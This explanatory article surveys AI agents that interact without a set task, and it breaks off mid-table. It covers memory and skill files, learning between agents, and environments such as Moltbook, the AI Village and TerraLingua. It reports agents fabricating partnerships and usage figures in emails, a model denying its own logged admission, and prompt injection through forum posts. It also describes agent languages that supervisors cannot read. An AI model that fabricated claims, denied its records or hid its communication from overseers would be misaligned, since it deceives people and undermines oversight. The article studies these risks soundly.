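# Open-ended social interaction and collective learning among AI agents

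## What does it mean for AI agents to interact without a set task?

In open-ended social interaction, AI agents communicate without an assigned task and choose for themselves whom to address, what to discuss and what to do next. In most multi-agent software, by contrast, people set a goal, divide the labour and connect the agents to reach it. Interest in open-ended interaction grew after January 2026, when Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, opened to the public. Researchers had proposed the idea earlier, partly because agents that talk to one another might also learn from one another, and so improve without a person preparing each lesson.

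### Agents, weights, context and memory

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can act over many steps. Users often state its goal in ordinary language, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the agent pursues it using, for example, a web browser, a computer interface and stored notes. Engineers call the connecting software "scaffolding", and the same model can behave quite differently in two agents with different scaffolding. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, trace an agent's behaviour to the model together with its memory, its tools and its surroundings, which include other agents.

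What an agent can draw on sits in three places. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model responds. Developers first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. They then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which is training that changes the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Ordinary conversation leaves the weights as they were. The context is the text that the model has before it at a given moment, such as its instructions and the conversation so far. It shapes the next output and then disappears unless something stores it. Memory is text that an agent saves outside its weights and reads again later. (In *AI Meets Brain* (2025) the same three appear as parametric memory, working memory and explicit external memory.)

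Suppose an agent orders groceries for a household. Its weights hold the general knowledge that pesto usually contains nuts. One day someone types that Ana is coming to dinner and can't eat nuts. That message is now in the agent's context, so it leaves pesto off the order. A month later, Ana is coming again. The old conversation is no longer in the context and didn't change the weights, so the agent may well order pesto unless it saved a note such as "Ana: no nuts" to a file that its software loads into the context at the start of each session.

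Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare stored memory to a shopping list. A list lets shoppers recognize items on paper, which is easier than recalling what the kitchen lacks, but it does not enlarge their own memory. As *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a bigger context gives the model more room within a session but no storage that lasts from one session to the next. Agents can also load skill files, which store written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing something new. Zhou and colleagues classify a record of how Tuesday's order went as memory, and a general procedure for planning dinners, distilled from many such records, as a skill.

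The AI Village, a long-running project in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat, shows how these parts work together. Kozobarich describes the routine in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each session begins with a prompt that describes the agent's identity, tools and current goal, and includes recent chat and the agent's memory file. The agent takes one action at a time. After 40 actions it decides what to add to the file, and when the file grows too long it writes a shorter version and continues from that. Because the file is only text, other agents can affect it. A remark from someone in the chat may end up there and appear in every later prompt.

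### Assigned teams and free-formed collectives

In an orchestrated system, people set the agents' roles, partners and goal in advance. *ChatDev* (2023), an early example, imitates a small software company. Work passes through design, coding and testing phases, each split into subtasks. In every subtask two agents talk, one as instructor and the other as assistant. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists the seven roles available: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. An agent receives its role before a task begins and may receive another in a later phase. The agents talk only to produce a program, and *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) describes discourse in systems like this as a by-product of carrying out the task.

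*Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024), a position paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, proposed free-formed collectives, in which agents interact "without pre-assigned relationships, roles, contexts, and objectives" and have full autonomy to choose their interlocutors, topics and actions. Unlike in *ChatDev*, no agent starts out as another's instructor or as the tester, nobody has told the agents that they work at a software company, and they have no program to deliver. "Contexts" here seems to mean a setting such as the software company, rather than the text a model receives as input.

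No working system meets the definition literally, because somebody chooses the model, pays for the computing and writes the first prompt. Even in the "cocktail party" that Lai and colleagues staged for ten agents, the researchers fixed the number of rounds at 30 and set a procedure for inviting a partner. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that agents built on language models carry strong expectations about social behaviour from their training, unlike the untrained learners of older multi-agent research. An agent with no assigned role may therefore still adopt one that is common in the human texts it was trained on.

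### Four questions for any group of agents

It is more useful to ask how far, and in what respects, a group is free-formed. Four questions are enough for any system: who sets the goals, who chooses the partners, what persists between meetings, and what the agents can reach outside. A coding team and a public forum for agents are good test cases. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, from the AI company Anthropic, documents coding teams, an experimental feature of the company's coding agent. Moltbook is the best-known public forum for agents.

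**Who sets the goals?** On the coding team, a user states the job and a lead agent breaks it into a shared list of tasks. The lead can assign a task to a particular teammate or leave it open for one to claim after finishing another, so even this work is not fully scripted. A forum has no such list. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that Moltbook gave its agents instructions and a platform, but no outside task for their interaction to serve. Any purpose an agent has there comes from its owner, who set it up to take part and may have told it how to behave.

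**Who chooses the partners?** In a team, the user or the lead agent decides how many teammates to start and what each one is for. Teammates can then message each other directly, but no one outside the team. A forum agent can answer a post from any of thousands of strangers, whose models and instructions it cannot inspect. The site still has some influence, because an agent can answer only the posts the site shows it.

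**What persists?** Each teammate on the coding team works in its own context. When the session ends, the software deletes the team's configuration, but the code stays, as does the task list on the user's machine, so that a resumed session can take it up. On a forum, the posts remain, and an agent that joins months later can read them. Whether an agent remembers its own last visit depends on its memory file. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compares agent societies in a table with separate columns for the platform's persistence and the individual agent's memory.

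**What can the agents reach outside?** The coding team edits real files and runs real commands, subject to permission prompts and any list of allowed tools. The forum itself offers only posts, comments and votes, so the coding team may be the less confined of the two. However, the forum's members also bring their own tools. *Agents of Chaos* concerns agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to persistent memory, tools, scheduling and messaging channels. Such an agent may have access to its owner's email while it reads strangers' posts. Each owner decides what their own agent can reach, so no single party controls this for all the forum's members.

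Many systems fall between these two. In the AI Village, Kozobarich reports, a goal such as creating a merchandise store lasts one to three weeks, and every few weeks the agents may choose individual goals. The agents have memory files and, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, can do anything a person can do at a computer, from sending e-mail to creating websites. Researchers can also vary one answer while keeping the task the same. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

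The same work by Anthropic distinguishes between an agent using another agent as a tool, with a defined request and reply, and dealing with it as a long-lived peer that has its own goals and is neither clearly above nor below it. Such peers become possible when nobody assigns agents their partners and something persists from one meeting to the next.

### Open-endedness, collective learning and socialization

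A process is open-ended when it has no fixed end state or final score, so new behaviour can keep appearing. People also use the word more loosely for goals whose steps nobody has specified. Tekofsky calls "raise money for charity" an open-ended goal in this sense, although people set the goal and can count the money afterwards.

Collective learning is a process in which what one agent finds out changes what others can do, and the gains build up. Ferrarotti and colleagues give a mathematical form to the first half of this. At time *t* each agent *i* has an internal state *h*ᵢ, roughly its current beliefs and ways of acting. An exchange function takes the states of all the agents and produces *d*ᵢ, the information that reaches agent *i*: messages it receives and actions it witnesses. The agent combines this with *e*ᵢ, its own observation of the environment, and a learning function *f*ᵢ yields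 its next state:

*h*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *f*ᵢ( *e*ᵢ(*t*+1), *d*ᵢ(*t*+1) )

Every agent is both a source and a receiver, unlike in an arrangement where a teacher instructs pupils. The formula does not require the new state to be better than the old one, so a group that passes round a false rumour satisfies it as well as one that passes round a proof. The requirement that gains build up is an additional, demanding condition. To show that a group meets it, an experimenter has to show that later agents can do something that earlier agents could not, and that they can do it because of what the earlier agents found out.

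Socialization is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents. The change need not be useful. Li and colleagues define socialization by what an observer can measure, and they exclude drift that would have occurred in the agent's writing anyway and variation that comes from outside the society. For example, an agent is socialized if its posts grow shorter over some weeks because short posts won votes, but not if its owner switched it to a different model or if its posts would have grown shorter without any readers. Telling these cases apart requires some comparison with an agent that had no such contact, and a log of the posts alone may not provide that comparison.

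A rule of behaviour is a norm when the members of a group follow it and expect one another to follow it. Shared behaviour without that expectation is not a norm. For example, a thousand copies of one model may all greet strangers politely because training made each of them do so, and they would still do so if they never met one another.

### Talking, learning and acting

"Letting agents interact" can refer to three proposals, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

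The most modest arrangement is to let agents talk freely, which changes only their contexts. One agent's words steer another's during the conversation, an effect Lai and colleagues call "cross-programming", but if the software then discards the transcript, each agent is as it was before.

A second proposal is to let agents learn from their conversations, which requires something to remain after a conversation ends. This may be a line in a memory file, a skill file that one agent writes and another loads, or a change in the weights if developers use the conversations as training data. Anyone can read a text file, but auditing the weights is hard because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, the relevant knowledge is spread over billions of numbers. In the extreme case, the agents form a closed group and learn only from one another's outputs, with no outside data or correction.

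The third is to let agents act on the world while they talk, with access to things like e-mail, code or money. This makes prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text from an outside source as an instruction, more dangerous. If a forum post tells its readers to forward their owners' passwords, an agent that can only talk might write a foolish reply. An agent that also keeps a memory might store the instruction and read it again a week later. An agent with access to its owner's accounts might send the passwords.

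The second and third proposals are independent. A team of coding agents acts on real files but may carry little from one project to the next, while agents in a sealed simulation could learn from one another for months without affecting anything outside it. Evidence that free conversation yields more varied ideas would therefore support the first proposal, and perhaps the second, but would not justify giving the agents access to email.

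### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters expect agents to keep improving without a person designing each step, to produce a wider range of ideas, and to learn cooperation by dealing with one another. Lai and colleagues hope for norms strong enough that a collective can resist bad behaviour by itself. Critics expect conformity, since copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, and contagion, since any channel that carries a useful technique will also carry an error or a hostile instruction. They also expect people to lose oversight. Anthropic warns that existing institutions assume supervision at human speed is enough, and little is known about how agents behave in complex groups, even where developers have made progress on alignment (how well an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend and can accept). The two camps overlap. Ferrarotti and colleagues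 pair each benefit with a risk, such as faster learning from peers and the faster spread of harmful behaviour, and Lai and colleagues also warn of echo chambers and of well-connected agents that spread misleading beliefs. Both sides can accept that good and bad behaviour will pass between agents, but they disagree about which will prevail and whether people would notice in time to step in.

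## How can one AI agent learn from another?

Suppose an agent that orders supplies for a café discovers that a wholesaler's website rejects any order whose date doesn't begin with the year. Other agents use the same site and keep failing. The discovery can spread in several ways. The first agent can mention it in a conversation, save it in a note or skill file that another agent later loads, post it on a forum, or correct the ordering script in a repository they all use. Developers can train the other agents' weights on records of successful orders. An operator can also copy the successful agent and switch off the rest. The group then gets better at ordering, although none of the failing agents learns anything.

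The update rule of Ferrarotti and colleagues, which appeared earlier, describes such exchanges in general. For a system of *n* models, its learning function *f*ᵢ and exchange function *φ*ₜ have these inputs and outputs:

*f*ᵢ : *D*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ → *H*ᵢ

*φ*ₜ : *H*₁ × … × *H*ₙ → *D*₁ × … × *D*ₙ

*D*ᵢ is the set of all social information that model *i* could receive, *E*ᵢ the set of observations it could make of its environment, and *H*ᵢ the set of internal states it could be in. In the update rule, *d*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are particular members of these sets at a given time. *φ*ₜ has a time subscript because the pattern of contact can change.

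A model's previous state enters *f*ᵢ only through *φ*ₜ, because *d*ᵢ includes the model's own past actions. This suits language-model agents, which keep nothing from one session to the next except what their software gives back to them. The notation doesn't specify where a state is stored or how long it lasts, and the channels differ in both. The formula doesn't cover selection, because it assumes a fixed set of models. In the table, a reset means stopping an agent and restarting it from the same model with an empty context.

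| Channel | What changes | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | Does a reset undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in context | What the receiver has before it | Until the session ends or the software trims the text | Anyone with the transcript | Yes |
| Saved memory and skill files | Files that the agent loads | Until someone edits or deletes them | Anyone with access to the files | No, unless the files go too |
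| Shared artefacts | The forum, repository or simulated world | As long as the artefact stays there | Anyone with access to the shared place | No |
| Weights | The numbers that determine the model's responses | Until further training or replacement | Whoever holds the weights, but the numbers are hard to interpret | No, someone must restore an earlier version |
| Selection | Which variants exist, and in how many copies | Until a later round replaces them | Whoever keeps the archive of variants | No, someone must bring back an earlier variant |

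### Text in the context

If the first agent writes "put the year first", the second can get its next order right. Researchers call this in-context learning. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite 2023 work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which found that reading examples had effects similar to a few steps of training on them.

An agent can learn about as much from reading a record of other agents' attempts as from its own experience. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one of them, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. Players scored from 0 to 5 depending on how far they got. Liu compared a single agent that played a game eight times and kept its whole history with eight fresh agents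 that played once each, after reading the complete record of screens and actions from earlier plays. The starting situation changed every time, so agents could reuse the rules but not a memorized sequence of moves. Liu tested three models on ten games each. For two models the results were about equal, and for the third, GPT-6 Astra, the fresh agents did slightly better than the single agent.

People can usually read what passes between two agents, but not always. *MAPLE* (2026) distinguishes text from hidden states, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads. Some systems carry hidden states over from one turn to the next to save computing, and people cannot read them. Agents can also write text that people cannot understand. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents invented languages, and some of these passed to weaker models that could not have invented them. A supervisor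 with a complete transcript in such a language would still not know what the agents had told each other.

### Notes and skill files

Full records are long, so agents usually pass on a summary. In Liu's main experiment, each of eight agents received only a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor, played once, and wrote a new note for its successor. A note that short could hold enough information, because each game had a reference note that stated all its rules within the limit, and every model that received this note came close to a full score.

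Even so, all six models learned less in the chain than alone. The notes did not carry over between 19 and 48 per cent of what a model gained from keeping its own history. For four of the models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent after four games. In the 2021 experiment that Liu adapted, chains of people did about as well as individuals, though the games were different.

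Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. Letting each writer consult the record of all earlier games, while keeping the notes the same length, recovered 70 and 82 per cent of the loss for the two strongest models, on the games where they lost most, and 40 per cent for a weaker one. Telling the writers to keep a list of confirmed, excluded and open points hardly helped. Liu's explanation is that when a rule takes several games to notice, writers early in the chain have only scattered observations of it. They don't know that these observations matter and leave them out, so the next agent can't combine them with its own. The games are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in real work. The code is not public, so checking the result requires rebuilding the games.

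*Illustration with invented numbers: retention.* Suppose a group keeps a fraction *f* of its knowledge from one round to the next and adds a fixed amount *a*. Its knowledge *K* then follows

*K*(*t*+1) = *f* · *K*(*t*) + *a*

Growth stops when the loss in a round, (1 − *f*)*K*, equals the gain *a*, at *K* = *a*/(1 − *f*). With *a* = 1, a group that keeps 90 per cent levels off at 10 units, and one that keeps 99 per cent levels off at 100. Starting from nothing, the two groups hold 6.5 and 9.6 units after ten rounds, so a short trial could easily fail to show how far apart they will end up. In reality *a* is unlikely to stay constant, since a group that knows more may discover things faster, or may have less left to discover.

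Liu's games, with their finite lists of rules, belong to the latter case. From one note to the next, GPT-6.1 Sol kept 89 per cent of the correct facts and added 14 per cent of the missing ones. If only these two rates mattered, the share of correct facts would level off at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56 per cent. The actual share reached about 50 per cent by the fifth note and stayed there. The agents kept most of what they had written, so their notes stayed incomplete mainly because they added so few new facts.

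*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that every night revises a library of skill files shared by many agents. During the day it records each agent's sessions, including the user's request, every action and every error message. It then groups the sessions by the skill file they used, so that successes and failures with the same instructions can be compared. A language-model agent reads each group and either revises the file, writes a new one or makes no change. The system tests the old and new versions on tasks from that day, keeps the new one only if it does better, and sends the accepted files to all agents by morning. In the café example, one successful order among ten failures would be enough to suggest the missing line about dates, even though the agents never communicate directly.

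Ma and colleagues argue that the library cannot get worse, because only improvements enter it, but this holds only if the nightly test is reliable. In their small trial, with eight users over six days, the score on search tasks rose from 30 to about 35 per cent after a night on which no skill file had changed, so some of the measured improvement is probably due to chance.

People can audit skill files, keep old versions and move them between systems, which *SkillsVote* (2026) counts as an advantage. But *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skill files on GitHub, found that maintainers mostly refine and complete them, while verification, recovery from failure and security lag behind. These gaps matter more once many agents load the same file, which may be malicious as well as mistaken. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) also lists duplicates and inconsistencies among the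 problems of shared repositories. Restarting an agent doesn't help if it loads the same bad file again, but the file is easy to delete once someone has found it.

### Shared artefacts

Agents can also learn from things others leave behind, such as a forum post, a piece of code or a tool in a simulated world, without meeting or even knowing of each other. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world, the agents' weights did not change, so any culture they built up had to be stored in the environment. The agents reused and extended one another's artefacts as long as they could find them. When the artefacts became invisible, each agent's work grew isolated and repetitive, and the culture's growth stalled.

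In an example with invented numbers, ten agents try to repair the same fault, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the fix. If they all post whatever works, every agent has the fix whenever at least one of them finds it. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so sharing raises each agent's chance of having the fix from 5 per cent to about 40 per cent.

The gain depends on the attempts being independent. If the ten agents are copies of one model and all make the same attempt, they succeed or fail together, and the figure falls back to 5 per cent. If they are only as varied as three independent agents, it is 14 per cent. The calculation also assumes that every reader finds the right post and can tell it from the wrong ones, which is hard in a crowded forum. Experiments are needed to show whether real groups do better by sharing.

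An artefact can outlast the agent that made it, and it remains when an agent that has read it is reset. Deleting a post keeps new readers from finding it, but agents that already copied it into their memory files still have the copy.

### Changes to the weights

Training can make lasting changes to a model based on what another agent does. Developers can train a model to imitate another agent's outputs, such as transcripts of successful orders, though this may also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. They can also use reinforcement learning in an environment with other agents, where the learner earns more reward if it makes use of what the others do.

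Research on this second method began before language-model agents, with learners that started with no knowledge. Ferrarotti and colleagues think that the theory from this research does not transfer well to language-model agents. A blank learner has to discover through reward that other agents are worth watching. A language-model agent already has social expectations from its training, takes its goal from a prompt, and adapts only through its context. If a group of such agents settles on a custom, the custom may come from their training, their prompts or their interaction, and researchers have to separate these influences. The proposed framework borrows from a long debate in psychology about whether a person's stable traits or the situation better explains behaviour.

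La Malfa and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing that groups of language models lack basic properties of multi-agent systems. They say developers should train the models in multi-agent settings and follow established principles instead of inventing a new framework. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that such training is one design choice and would not settle how influence spreads among agents that already know a great deal.

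Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, showed that a blank learner can acquire a general ability to imitate. Their agents, at Google DeepMind, moved through a simulated landscape with several spheres. An agent gained a point for each sphere it entered in the correct order and lost one for a mistake. The order changed with every episode, and with five spheres a random guess was right one time in twelve. During part of the training an expert, a scripted bot that knew the order, was there to watch. The researchers measured cultural transmission as

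CT = ½ · ( *A*(full) − *A*(solo) ) / *E* + ½ · ( *A*(half) − *A*(solo) ) / *E*

The three *A* terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, never appears, or leaves halfway, and *E* is the expert's own score. An agent that ignores the expert gets a value near 0. An agent that only follows gets about 0.75, because it does well for the whole episode when the expert stays but for only half of it when the expert leaves. An agent that carries on correctly after the expert has left approaches 1.

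In a simple version of the task, the agent at first explored with little success, then learned to follow the expert bot, and then to remember the order once the bot had gone. In the end it could work out the order by experiment, without the bot. An agent trained without the bot learned to avoid the spheres altogether. The agent needed memory and an extra training objective, predicting the bot's position, which made it attend to the bot. It learned to remember because the bot was absent at random times during training.

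To check that the information came from the expert, the researchers had the expert demonstrate one of two equally good directions. Over 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed matched the direction it had seen. The agent copied errors just as faithfully, and after a wrong demonstration it kept to the wrong path when alone. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had never had a reason to doubt one. Such an agent's weights store the ability to imitate, and the network's short-term memory holds the order for a particular episode.

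Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, adapted this measure to a more complex world, Multi-Agent Craftax, and found no benefit from watching experts. The world resembles the video game Minecraft and has 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent needs wood to make a table and a table to make a pickaxe. Ye and colleagues first trained experts, then placed a new learner among them and updated only the learner. The learner could see the experts all the time, only for the first 50 steps of each episode, or never.

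Learners averaged 15.4 achievements per episode if they never saw an expert, 14.4 if they saw one throughout, and 14.7 if they saw one only at the start. The experts averaged 15.8. The transmission score was −0.056 ± 0.083. With an added training objective of predicting what other agents would do, it was −0.010 ± 0.080. Both scores are indistinguishable from zero.

This is weaker evidence against imitation than it seems, because the learner that never saw an expert came within half an achievement of the experts' score, which left almost nothing to gain from watching. The experts were present but invisible in that condition, so that every learner could use what they built. In the world of spheres, by contrast, a learner without an expert earned nothing. Ye and colleagues give another reason, which is that agents did not stay within sight of each other. When the researchers rewarded them for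 staying close, the agents did so but completed fewer achievements, perhaps because they had less time to explore and gather resources.

In other runs, four learners started from scratch with no expert, and these agents did help one another. When agents used a crafting table, they used their own less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the four agents' tables. Their overall scores were similar to those of a lone learner, but they more often reached harder achievements such as placing a furnace. They didn't have to imitate anyone to benefit, because an agent could save wood by using a table that another had left behind, much as a programmer can save work by using a script from a shared repository.

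Newer studies continue both lines of research. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), simulated learners watched an expert search for rewards in a space whose layout could change. They acquired a reusable model of that space without any mechanism for inferring what the expert believed or wanted. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) extends the approach to language models. It turns fine-tuning into conversations in which a student model learns to use a teacher's feedback.

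Once a lesson is in a model's weights, it is hard to find and remove. *Learning to Remember* (2026) advises developers in sensitive fields to keep outside records of where such knowledge came from, and to test whether an update has affected unrelated behaviour. Revision is also expensive and, according to *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), can damage what the model learned earlier. If the wholesaler changes its date format again, someone can correct a note in a minute. A model trained on the old format needs more training, or its developers must go back to an earlier version and lose everything else it has learned since.

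### Selection

A group can improve even if no agent in it learns from another. An operator can test several variants and build the next generation from those that did well. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes systems that keep an archive of working agents with their code, test results and ancestry. The archive includes lower-scoring variants because their descendants may eventually outperform those of the current top scorer.

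Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, combine selection with sharing. Their variants differ in the scaffolding around the model, and its weights stay the same. In each round the system picks two parents from the archive by the formula

score = *α* · √nov

Here *α* is the agent's performance on coding tasks, and nov measures how much the set of tasks it can solve differs from those of the four most similar agents. For example, an agent with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while a weaker but more unusual one with 0.5 and 0.09 scores 0.15 and ranks higher. The records of both parents, including code changes, a failed attempt at a task and its error logs, then go into a common pool. Each parent reads the pool and proposes changes to its own code, which produces a child. Children that run and can do basic coding join the archive. In earlier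 systems of this kind, the lines of descent were isolated, so one line could not use a trick that another had found.

Because the changes are in code, people can read them and trace when each one was made, and the operator can restore an earlier version. However, selection copies the whole variant, including traits that the test did not measure. If the café agent that gets its dates right also orders too much milk, every copy will do the same.

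## Which shared environments for AI agents have been built or proposed?

The design of a shared environment determines what agents perceive, what they can do, what they remember, what pressures they face and who watches them, so it limits what they can learn from one another. Most of the environments built so far are simulated worlds. The main exceptions are Moltbook and the AI Village, where agents use real computers on the open internet. The agents' weights stay fixed in all of these, unlike in environments made for training, such as Ye and colleagues' Craftax world or the cooperation games of the company Softmax.

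### Smallville and Project Sid

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues at Stanford placed 25 language-model agents in Smallville, a simulated town. Later builders, including Akkil, Kokku and colleagues in *Emergence World* (2026), treat this work as the start of the field. Each agent's software recorded what the agent observed and rated each entry for importance. It also periodically prompted the model to draw broader conclusions and added them to the record. These conclusions let an agent act on a general impression of a neighbour without rereading every conversation.

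The agents in Smallville faced little pressure. Runs covered one to seven simulated days, no agent went hungry or died, and according to *TerraLingua* the roles were fixed and the town hardly changed. The researchers were testing whether the agents' social behaviour would look believable, so it didn't matter that an agent could chat all day without consequences.

Project Sid (2024), from the company Altera, ran up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. Altera reports that the agents took up specialized roles on their own, managed resources together and passed on cultural norms, including a religion. The runs lasted four hours, or 12 days of game time, which is too short to reveal slow changes in behaviour. The agents' underlying models had also been trained on text about trades and religions, so the agents may not have invented them.

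### A world of mortal agents and lasting texts

*TerraLingua*, the March 2026 study of shared artefacts, adds scarcity and death. Each run begins with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. At every step an agent perceives the food, agents and artefacts within a fixed distance, any messages broadcast nearby, its own energy and remaining lifespan, and a short note it wrote at the previous step. It can then take one action, such as moving, giving energy to a neighbour or taking some from it, producing an offspring, or creating, editing, carrying or destroying an artefact (a named piece of text on a square). An agent dies when its energy runs out, or after 100 steps at the latest. Runs last up to 3,000 steps, so knowledge from early in a long run survives only if agents pass it on in messages or artefacts.

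After a run, a separate language model, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, reads the logs and labels the agents' behaviour. It also scores each artefact for novelty and works out which earlier artefacts influenced it. Nobody inside the world evaluates the agents.

The researchers compared eight versions of this world, with five runs of each. The table gives averages for six of them.

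| Version | How it differs from the standard one | Length of run (steps) | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Inert | Agents can create artefacts but not see them | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No motivation | The prompt states only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | As long memory, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
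| Creative | The prompt urges agents to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |

The agents accumulated written artefacts that built on earlier ones. In one standard run, notes about first encounters led to proposals for cooperation, which led to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a master plan that drew on other artefacts mapping the food. Elsewhere, artefacts that ordered everyone to report to a "command hub" were followed by manifestos for independence, and then by new orders. The longest line of descent in a standard run had an average depth of 175. Artefacts circulated mostly within communities. About 41 per cent of the agents in a community read a typical artefact, compared with 6 per cent of those outside it.

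Most artefacts repeated earlier ones, and in the standard version only 0.4 per cent received a medium or high score for novelty. When the prompt urged creativity, agents wrote a great deal but neglected food and offspring, and their populations lasted barely longer than a single lifespan. Runs were less than half as long when agents were shown more of the past, which the researchers attribute to a heavier cognitive load. The world with abundant food differs from the long-memory world only in its food supply, yet its populations died out sooner and its communities showed the most aggression and dominance.

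The researchers conclude that cumulative culture can arise among language-model agents, but their evidence is stronger for documents than for abilities. The populations that could not see artefacts lasted longest, and the researchers suggest this may be because each agent had less to process. Depth of descent also depends on how long a run lasts. Abundant worlds reached a depth of 102 in a quarter of the steps, so their lines of descent grew about twice as fast as the standard ones. The study's complexity scores measure vocabulary, syntax and how predictable a text is. They do not test whether late agents were better than early ones at finding food or staying alive, and collective learning requires a gain of that kind.

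### Real computers in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, runs the AI Village, where each agent has a Linux computer and a Google workspace. The environment has no map, food or death. The public can watch the agents and read their chat logs, memories and reasoning. The project began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. Tekofsky reports that it had hosted 19 models and set 16 goals by the end of that year, and Kozobarich later counted 27 agents working eight hours a day. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, the organisers now keep the newest models apart from the others so that less capable agents do not distract them. They rarely remove an agent because they want to see what culture develops over months.

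While people could still join the chat, the agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. After the organisers closed the chat to visitors, the agents sold $200 worth of merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, which lacked a control condition. One agent's newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week. The agents ran these later projects with almost no human help, although many of the customers and readers already followed the Village.

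Contact between the agents sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. OpenAI's model o3 once claimed to have a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents accepted this false claim, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. In a contest to win as many games as possible, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without a shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had tried. The contest is a small but clear case of useful learning through the context. However, Tekofsky also mentions a few trials in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals, and it typically did about as well as the whole group.

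Agents also made false claims to people outside the Village. Tekofsky's team found that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented partnerships or users, though only dozens reached anyone. Kozobarich traces one such claim through the agents' memory. The agents had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated refusal, which the agents saved as proof that their tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that Heifer's teams used it to check more than 100 million people. In 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, the organisers found only 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did so.

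The Village comes closest to a free-formed collective when the agents choose their own goals. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) summarizes one such week in December 2025, when much of what the agents chose to do concerned their own tools. They first wrote elaborate reports about supposed computer bugs, until an organiser reminded them that most of these were their own errors. They then built dashboards and a protocol for managing memory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to receive a file.

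In 2026 the agents still had trouble using what they had recorded. Kozobarich found that they write guides and lists of lessons but seldom return to them, even though they can now search the Village's history. Agreement within the group can also outweigh the evidence. In a game where some agents were secretly saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat to being one and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet kept denying it, and by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records. During the same game the agents voted out a player that had suffered a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the failure the next day, but the agents let their vote stand, and one saved a note that the player had falsely claimed platform issues. A person watching such a group may therefore spot an error and still fail to correct it.

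Tekofsky calls these events existence proofs. Each model has only one instance in the Village, with one memory, so observers can't tell whether a habit comes from the model itself or from what that instance saved to memory. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro logged its own misclicks as system bugs and then expected more bugs, but a fresh copy might not have done so.

### Towns run by different models

Emergence World, from the startup Emergence AI, runs the same simulated town with different models. Ten agents with set professions share more than 40 locations, with weather copied from New York. They can read live news and search the internet. They have over 120 tools, many of which work only in a particular place. For example, an agent must go to the town hall to vote. Each agent keeps a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent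 dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn mainly by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also propose laws, which pass with 70 per cent support. The software logs every action for the researchers.

Emergence AI compared five towns over 15 days. The crime counts in the table come from the company's online announcement, *Emergence World*, and cover punches, thefts and acts of arson that succeeded.

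| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 55 to 85% in favour |
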